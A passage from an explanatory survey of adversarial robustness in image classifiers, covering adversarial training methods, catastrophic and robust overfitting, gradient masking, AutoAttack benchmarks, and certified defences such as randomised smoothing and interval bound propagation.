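Mądry and colleagues knew of no earlier defence that had achieved this against such a broad set of attacks. After ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a similar network, also trained ordinarily, had 0% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

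Robustness also requires a larger network. A robust classifier has to keep the whole box of allowed changes around each image on the right side of its decision boundary, so the boundary has to be more complicated. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

### TRADES: balancing clean and robust loss

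The objective of Mądry and colleagues includes only the loss on attacked inputs, so a developer can't choose how much accuracy on clean inputs to give up for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a method with a setting that controls this trade-off.

They start by splitting a model's errors under attack into two groups. Natural errors are inputs the model gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary errors are inputs it gets right but which lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change can push them across. TRADES has a term for each:

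min over θ of E [ L(f(x; θ), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x; θ), f(x + δ; θ)) ]

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the clean and attacked inputs, whether or not the clean answer was right. Raising 1/λ gives the second term more weight. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

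The second term also changes how the attack starts. At δ = 0 the two outputs are identical, so their difference is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The program therefore adds a little random noise to the image before the first PGD step.

On a larger network, TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under a 20-step PGD attack. The model from Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% and 47.0% in the same comparison. TRADES also won a 2018 competition on defences with about 2,000 submissions.

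### The cost of the attacks

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training with K steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With ten attack steps, a model that ordinarily trains in ten days would take about 110 days on the same hardware. In tests by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step training took 5,418, about seven times as long rather than the eight times expected from the formula.

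Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training to avoid the extra computation. A single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the input, so the program uses each pass to update the weights θ and the perturbation δ. To give the attack several steps, it trains on the same batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for seven-step PGD training. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

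In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to FGSM but started each attack from a random change within the budget. This "fast" method uses two backward passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights. They also sped up all the methods with half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate (the step size η) that rises and then falls during training. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with these improvements, for ε = 8/255 and a test attack of 50 PGD steps with ten random restarts.

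| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| FGSM with a random start and a step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM without a random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |

In Wong and colleagues' own table, the robust accuracy of their fast method is 4.6 percentage points lower than that of PGD training, although they describe the two as equally effective. Much of the time saved came from the general improvements. Mądry and colleagues' original code took 4,966 minutes on the same type of graphics card. With the improvements, PGD training took 17.5 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, and the fast method took 6.3.

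The fast method makes a bigger difference on ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs. With four graphics cards and ε = 2/255, Wong and colleagues trained a model to 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours, while free training took 52 hours to reach the same accuracy.

Another way to save time is to attack fewer images. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) ran PGD on only a quarter of each batch and trained on the resulting adversarial images plus all the clean ones. The better method in the paper favours images near the decision boundary, where the correct class scores only slightly above or below its closest rival. On CIFAR-10, it gave 40.3% robust accuracy, compared with 38.0% when every image was attacked and 30.2% when the quarter was chosen at random.

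The comparison with random selection suggests that the choice of images matters, but the comparison with full PGD training is less convincing because the 38.0% baseline is weak. Wong and colleagues got 50.7% from full training on a similar network, under a stronger test attack. Training time fell by only 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes, although Ye and colleagues call this nearly a twofold reduction. Attacking a quarter of the images should in theory cut the number of gradient passes by about two-thirds.

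Generating attacks for large models is demanding because ordinary training already takes so much computation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training*, propose running all the attacks and updates on a quantum computer. The main part of the computation would grow very slowly with the size of the model, but only if training is stable and sparse, and if the computer can load the data and read out the weights efficiently. Their simulation used a digit classifier with 60 trainable parameters, so the method is not yet practical for large models.

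### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training without a random start failed completely in the table from Wong and colleagues, who named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The model becomes somewhat robust at first, then suddenly loses all its robustness to PGD, often within a single epoch. The loss does not show in its accuracy on clean images.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested the model only with FGSM would think it had become twice as robust.

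FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear within the budget. During the collapse, the loss becomes sharply curved around the images. Following the gradient, FGSM reaches a point that the model classifies correctly and misses much more damaging points elsewhere within the budget. From then on, the program trains the model on examples that no longer expose its errors.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show in *SORA* how narrow this false robustness can be. They trained a model with FGSM at ε = 8/255 until it collapsed, then tested it with FGSM at other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so a much smaller change did more damage. They call this "epsilon overfitting" because the model has adapted to particular sizes of change.

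Wong and colleagues thought a random start prevented the collapse by making the training examples more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD training in which every value changed by exactly +ε or −ε, which removed much of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety wasn't essential.

They think a random start followed by clipping makes the overall change smaller on average, and that the gradient is a better guide over shorter distances. If so, FGSM should work with a smaller step and no randomness. Without a random start, a step of 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with one, although they stopped both runs early to avoid a collapse.

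A random start offers only limited protection. With it, FGSM training worked at budgets up to 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Longer training is also risky. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports experiments in which the random start only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

A developer can catch the collapse by regularly running PGD on a small batch, and can keep the last robust version of the model. Training can also recover from a collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a run that switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the model collapsed. The model collapsed and recovered several times, and was robust at the end of training.

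Other methods try to prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction, which keeps the loss close to linear. It prevented the collapse even at large perturbation budgets. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes N-FGSM as using stronger starting noise and leaving out the clipping.

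SORA, the method from Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the attack's step size during training. It compares the input gradients before and after the attack step, and takes smaller steps when the two diverge. The weight update already requires nearly all of this information, so the comparison adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, a similar measure began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse with the same settings for all their datasets and networks. This is useful because trying many settings would soon use up the time that one-step training saves.

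### Robust overfitting

A model trained with a strong attack can still lose robustness, though more slowly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with PGD and found its robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images was still falling. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

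In robust overfitting, the model gets better at resisting attacks on its training images in ways that don't carry over to new images. This surprised researchers because large networks can usually train for a long time without losing accuracy on clean test images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the model version that scored highest. They compared early stopping with other common remedies on a smaller network. The "best" column gives the highest robust accuracy on the test set at any point in training.

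| Remedy | At the end of training | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Penalty on the squared size of weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Masking part of each image (cutout) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Blending pairs of images (mixup) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra images labelled by a classifier | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent advantage of TRADES. Zhang and colleagues reported results from a model saved before robust overfitting set in. When Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training at its best point, the same type of network reached 57.7% accuracy under the same attack, slightly above the 56.6% for TRADES. Both figures are a little optimistic because the researchers chose the stopping point using the test set.

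Extra data was the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images, labelled by an ordinarily trained classifier. More images make it harder for the model to succeed by memorising each one. However, robust accuracy varied widely between epochs, so they still needed early stopping to reach 59.8%.

TRADES can use unlabelled images directly, because its second term compares two of the model's outputs and doesn't involve the correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version whose first term also uses labels from an ordinarily trained classifier. Researchers have since also trained on images from generative models, which helps when there are no more suitable photographs to collect.

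A recent alternative is to limit how much the weights change in each epoch. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, mix the old and new weights at the end of each epoch and continue training from the mixture:

θ ← λθ_old + (1 − λ)θ_new

In this formula, λ is the share of the old weights, and it increases towards 1 during training. With λ = 0.9, for example, the model keeps only a tenth of the movement it made in that epoch. Liu and colleagues report that mixing the weights this way reduces both the swings in robust accuracy early in training and the decline later. Their theorem shows that the mixture's predictions stay close to those of the old model when λ is near 1. That explains why the model changes more slowly, but doesn't prove that the model will be more robust on new images.

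### Why a low training loss proves nothing

The min-max objective uses the worst change within the budget, but the training loop uses whichever change PGD happens to find. Finding the true worst is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion note, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every network. If δ_PGD is the change PGD finds, then:

L(f(x + δ_PGD; θ), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

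Training lowers the left side, but security depends on the right side, which can remain high. In the extreme case, called catastrophic overfitting, the model has a low loss under the training attack but fails on every image under a stronger one. Proving security would require an upper limit on the right side, which certified methods calculate. The linear classifier at the start of this section has an exact formula for the worst change, so a simple calculation proves its prediction is safe for any ε below 0.1.

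Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum loss. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of ten images, five from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses for each image were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

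"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compares restricting attackers to gradient-based methods with the limit on computing power that cryptographers assume. But cryptographers let the attacker use any method within that limit, while the paper's conjecture about robustness covers only attacks that use gradients. Even a gradient-based attack can miss many adversarial examples if it runs for only a few steps. The paper's CIFAR-10 model was 50.0% accurate under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the number used in training, and 45.8% accurate under twenty.

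Even an exact solution to the inner problem would cover only the training images. In robust overfitting, a model gets better at resisting attacks on those images while becoming easier to attack on new ones.

Researchers can sometimes prove robustness after training. Wong and colleagues used an exact verification program on a small MNIST classifier they had trained with their fast method. For 96.8% of the test images, the program proved that the classifier gives the correct answer under any change up to ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.3, the budget they had used in training, the calculation was too large to finish in a reasonable time. For the same reason, they couldn't verify their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

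## Measured robustness and proved robustness

A developer can test a classifier's robustness by attacking it and counting the failures, or by trying to prove that no attack within the budget would work. For the same classifier and test images, the robustness figure from attacks may be too high and the one from proofs too low, so the true figure lies between them.

### Why an attack gives an upper bound

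A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no allowed change δ produces a wrong answer, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define it. Nobody can try every δ. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2^3072 possibilities. A measured figure is therefore only an upper bound, which further attacks can lower but never raise. For any attacks A and B:

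true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under A and B together ≤ accuracy under A alone

A model's measured accuracy can vary widely with the attack used. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one fast training method on CIFAR-10 reached 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks described below. Even a strong set of attacks can fail where another attack succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack for a different kind of limit, on how many pixels the attacker may change. On CIFAR-10 models, it succeeded in 455 cases that an established ensemble had missed, and failed in 263 where the ensemble succeeded. Testing with either alone would have overestimated the models' robustness.

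The bound holds only if the attack respects the budget. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, corrected an earlier version of their evaluation because a bug had made the changes ten times larger than the defence allowed. The bound also applies only to the images tested. With 10,000 test images and a measured accuracy of 75%, accuracy on new images of the same kind could differ by about 0.9 percentage points either way from sampling error alone.

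### Models that hide their gradients

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless, which is called gradient masking. For example, a developer might round every colour value in an image to one of 16 levels before the image reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow and fails. The adversarial examples still exist, though, and an attacker can find them with another method.

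Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. The papers all claimed that their defences withstood white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Some contained a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient, some added randomness that made each gradient misleading, and others ran such long calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or became extremely large.

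The researchers had a method for handling each. For rounding, the attacker runs the real model forwards but computes the gradient as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For very long calculations, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of different variables. These methods broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues kept about 47% accuracy.

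A few simple checks can expose masking. If the attacker may change every pixel by any amount, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that one classifier for reading ballot marks still scored 16% under such an attack, which means that the attack failed, not that the model was robust. More attack steps should also do at least as much damage as fewer, and an attacker who sees the gradients should do better than one who doesn't. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) applies that last check to two earlier defences and finds that black-box attacks beat AutoAttack on both, a sign of masking. The catastrophic overfitting described in the last section is also a form of masking, which the network learns by itself during training.

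A defence can pass all these checks and still fall to an attack designed for it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore argues that tests with non-adaptive attacks are of very limited use, and that researchers must actively try to defeat their own defence. Many took this advice but didn't try hard enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 defences from top conferences, most of which had come with some adaptive evaluation. None of the 13 was plain adversarial training. No single method worked against all of them. For each defence, the researchers worked out which part mattered and wrote a loss function that targeted it. The final attacks were often simpler than the ones the defenders had tried.

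The pattern continued in 2024, when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues examined a defence that combined a model's internal results at several noisy image resolutions. This severely masked the model's gradients. Standard adaptive attacks cut the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

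Adaptive attacks need an expert's time for each defence, so their results are hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack as a fixed test that anyone can run without choosing settings. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with an automatic step size. The program starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far.

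2. APGD with a targeted loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has a weakness. If a network multiplies all its class scores by a large constant, its answers stay the same but the gradient can become too small for the computer to represent. The second attack uses a ratio of differences between scores, which such scaling leaves unchanged. In its simplest form, the loss is −(z_y − z_other)/(z_1st − z_3rd), where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. AutoAttack uses a version that tries to push the image into one chosen wrong class at a time.

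3. FAB. This attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, then checks whether the change fits the budget. At each step, it treats the boundary as flat and moves towards it.

4. Square Attack. This one uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the model's scores get worse, so it can succeed when a model masks its gradients.

Croce and Hein ran the test on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

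RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, accepts only classifiers that AutoAttack can test fairly. A model must have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and produce its answer without running an optimisation procedure. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, although RobustBench acknowledges an exception for methods with provable guarantees. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy found for each model. One 2020 model scored 65.88% under AutoAttack but is listed at 65.87% because an additional attack fooled it on one more of the 10,000 images.

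The rules make scores comparable, but they also give developers a fixed target. A model that resists these four attacks but not others will rank too high until somebody attacks it in another way.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The most contested budget is ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The model from Mądry and colleagues has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 45.8% they measured with 20 PGD steps, so years of better attacks have lowered its measured accuracy very little. The accuracy of TRADES fell further, from 56.6% under PGD to 53.1% under AutoAttack.

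Most later progress came from more data and larger networks. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled photographs, and Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) combined extra photographs with a much larger network. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained on images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) then gained 0.4 points by redesigning the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) used a larger network and 500 million training images, nearly all synthetic. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*MeanSparse*, 2024) modified that finished model and raised its score further. Wu, Song and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) switched to a vision transformer, a type of network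 that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
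| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found 98 models on this leaderboard in July 2026. The model from Amini and colleagues still ranked first, and none of the models were from after 2024.

The leading score needs some caution because its method, MeanSparse, partly masks gradients. MeanSparse adds a filter throughout a network that has already been adversarially trained. When an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also makes the gradient zero for those values.

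Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking and offer two pieces of evidence that the gain is real. First, the filter raised a small network's accuracy under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, from 57.4% to 60.3%. Second, they designed an adaptive attack that avoids changes the filter would block. The filter had raised the small network's accuracy under 50-step PGD from 51.6% to 53.9%, and the adaptive attack lowered it only to 53.6%. However, this attack doesn't use the obvious method from Athalye and colleagues, which is to compute the gradient as if the filter weren't there, and they describe testing it on the small network, not the record holder. The 75.0% from Wu and colleagues is probably the safer figure to quote, because it comes from TRADES training without such a filter.

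For ImageNet, the usual budget is half as large, ε = 4/255. The top model in Bunzel's snapshot is a transformer with the MeanSparse filter, at 62.1%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses. Its model, from a project called AdvXL, has about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned web images, while nearly all the models on the leaderboard used only ImageNet. To reduce the computation, the researchers first trained the model on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger ones. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, according to their code repository.

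### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could take the CIFAR-10 record. They trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For perfect synthetic images, the main formula is:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The constants A, B, α, β and E come from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. This remaining loss corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that accuracy would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. The best model in the study took more than 10^21 operations.

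The formulas were useful at smaller scales. According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget, and a network with less than a third as many parameters then beat it by about one point using the same computation. The ceiling is less certain because it depends on extrapolating the formula across roughly nine orders of magnitude, and because all the networks in the study were WideResNets.

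The researchers looked for independent evidence in the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made their best model misclassify. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the altered images. They judged 727 invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people labeled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

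This is a small study whose three participants knew what it was about, and the attack targeted the network rather than people. It does show that a change of 8/255 can alter the correct answer for some images, contrary to the benchmark's usual assumption. Without these invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%, so most of the gap between them remains.

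Progress since then fits the prediction of slow gains. The best score has risen by 1.6 points, and that increase came from the filter. Wu and colleagues used a different type of network and scored 1.3 points higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' model, which suggests that better designs can still help. But progress may also have stalled because researchers moved on to other problems, since nobody seems to have used close to the computation needed to test the ceiling. AdvXL's large gain on ImageNet shows that scale can still help where models have been small for the task.

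Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric reason for the difficulty. They generated images that a network confidently assigns to a given class, such as "cat", and estimated how many independent directions those images span. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of a class. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the best had far more than real photographs do. This correlation doesn't show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust.

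### Proof by adding noise

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model's prediction is correct and has a certificate, which is a proof that no change to the input within the budget alters the prediction. No future attack within that budget can reduce accuracy on the test inputs below that share.

Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for very large networks because it treats them as black boxes. In the version from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), the system adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for any change with an L2 norm below:

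R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28.

The formula works because noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. If the attacker moves the image slightly, most of the noisy copies the classifier might see were already likely before, so the vote can't change much. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, that boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations away, or 0.64. An attacker who moves the image by 0.64 puts it exactly on the boundary, where the vote is tied. The formula gives the same answer:

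R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

A radius of 0.64 protects against arbitrary changes of only up to 0.0116 per value, or about 3/255, because changing all 3,072 values by t produces a change with an L2 norm of t√3072, or about 55t. Covering the 8/255 budget used on RobustBench would require a radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the classifier would then have to choose the same class for 99.975% of the noisy copies. More noise would increase the radius for the same percentage, but it would also make the images harder to recognise.

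The system can't calculate p_A exactly, so it estimates a value that p_A very probably exceeds. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ with this sample size. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so a company that runs the underlying network once per image to save time gets no guarantee.

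On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for an L2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so if the attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 lets each value change by only a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. AdvXL's measured accuracy was almost the same, 70.4%, at a radius of 2. A developer has to choose between a proof for small changes and an estimate for changes four times as large.

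### Proof by tracking intervals

Interval bound propagation calculates how far the attacker can move every value inside a network. It starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each input value and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. If the centres of a layer's input intervals are c and their half-widths r, a linear layer with weights W and constants b gives new centres and half-widths:

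c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r

|W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, a common network component that turns negative numbers into zero, the program does the same to any negative end of an interval. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

For the two-value linear classifier in the last section, with ε = 0.05, the centre is 0.3 and the half-width is 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.15. The score stays between 0.15 and 0.45, so the program certifies the positive class.

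In deeper networks, the intervals become too wide because the method doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the method returns an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Because of this extra width, the method can fail to certify an input even when no attack exists. The extra width builds up over many layers, and at ordinary budgets the method usually certifies almost nothing for a network that had only normal adversarial training.

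Certified training makes a network's robustness easier to prove. The program minimises the highest loss the intervals allow, instead of the loss at a point PGD has found. This is an upper limit on the true worst loss, so lowering it gives real security, but it restricts the network so strongly that clean accuracy falls. Newer methods combine the two losses. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) used one of these methods, MTL-IBP, to certify about 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 35% at 8/255. They used a slower, more exact verifier after training, because intervals alone would have certified fewer images. SortNet (2022) reached about 40% at 8/255 with a network built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to an input value.

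The table lists published certified results for CIFAR-10 alongside the best measured ones. The smoothing result is from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), who used a diffusion model as the classifier.

| Budget | Certified accuracy | Measured accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of 0.5 | Just over 70%, with randomised smoothing | 87.3%, with MeanSparse |
| 8/255 per value | About 40%, with SortNet | 75.3%, with MeanSparse |

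The figures in each row come from different models, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on a single true value. SortNet classifies only about 55% of clean images correctly, so its accuracy under attack can't reach 75%. The MeanSparse model's true robustness may be close to 75%, or a new attack could reduce its accuracy to below 40%, although that seems unlikely given how little accuracy the older adversarially trained models have lost since 2017.

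### Robustness to random changes

Some users care less about the worst possible change than about how often a change causes trouble. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the model still gives the correct answer after a random change:

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ; θ) = y), with δ drawn from a stated distribution

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as more relevant to practice than worst-case robustness, because many applications need only keep the risk below an acceptable level. It is also much easier to measure. If a tester tries 3,000 random changes to one image and the model answers correctly every time, the failure rate for that image is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

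The two measures can differ greatly. In the last section's linear example with 3,072 values, random changes typically moved the score by about 0.017, while the worst change moved it by 0.96. If an image's score is 0.1 above the boundary, random changes fool the classifier only a few times in a billion, but an attacker who can compute gradients succeeds every time. High probabilistic robustness is therefore good evidence that a classifier will withstand camera noise or transmission errors, provided that the tester chose a realistic distribution, but poor evidence that it will withstand such an attacker. Even an attacker limited to random guesses can keep trying. If each guess has a 0.1% chance of fooling the classifier, a thousand independent guesses have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

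PRBench compares 13 training methods using 229 models and seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training gave better worst-case and probabilistic robustness than methods designed specifically for probabilistic robustness, which is robustness to random changes. Those methods did have higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test results. Adversarial training therefore usually makes a model robust to random changes as well, while training for random changes doesn't protect it against an attacker.

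Randomised smoothing connects measured and proved robustness. The probability p_A measures how steady the underlying classifier is under random noise, and the voting turns that measurement into a guarantee against every change within the radius. Without the voting, p_A provides no guarantee about the worst case.

### What a buyer can conclude

Suppose a supplier offers an image classifier with 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The model fails on at least a quarter of the test images, through known attacks or its ordinary mistakes. The other three quarters have survived only the attacks tried so far. The buyer can therefore use the figure to reject a model that is too weak, but shouldn't rely on a model because of this figure alone where a single successful attack would be a disaster. The buyer should ask whether someone independent has tried an adaptive attack, and should trust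 the figure less if the defence adds randomness, filters or rounding to an ordinary network.

By contrast, a certified accuracy of 40% at the same budget means that at least 40% of the test images are classified correctly under every attack within the budget, apart from any stated chance of error. The supplier can also calculate a certificate for each new input in use, so the system could send uncertified inputs to a person. A certified answer can still be wrong.

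A probabilistic figure, such as correct answers for 99.9% of random changes, helps a buyer plan for faults and noise, but a buyer who expects attackers should ask for one of the other two.

All three kinds of number apply only to the model, dataset and budget used to obtain them. A result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how a model will perform on images from a factory's own inspection camera. A buyer who runs a quantised copy needs the supplier to repeat the test or the proof on that copy.

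## Attacks outside the training set-up, and the cost in accuracy

Adversarial training prepares a model for one set of changes, usually all those that alter no colour value by more than ε. An attacker who wants a classifier to misread a photograph can instead rotate it, cover part of it or put a sticker on the object before taking the picture. Robust accuracy measured within ε is a poor predictor of how often these attacks will work.

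### Robust in one norm, weak in another

The usual budget limits the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value, so an attacker makes many tiny changes. The L1 norm instead adds up the sizes of all the changes, which lets an attacker make a few large ones.

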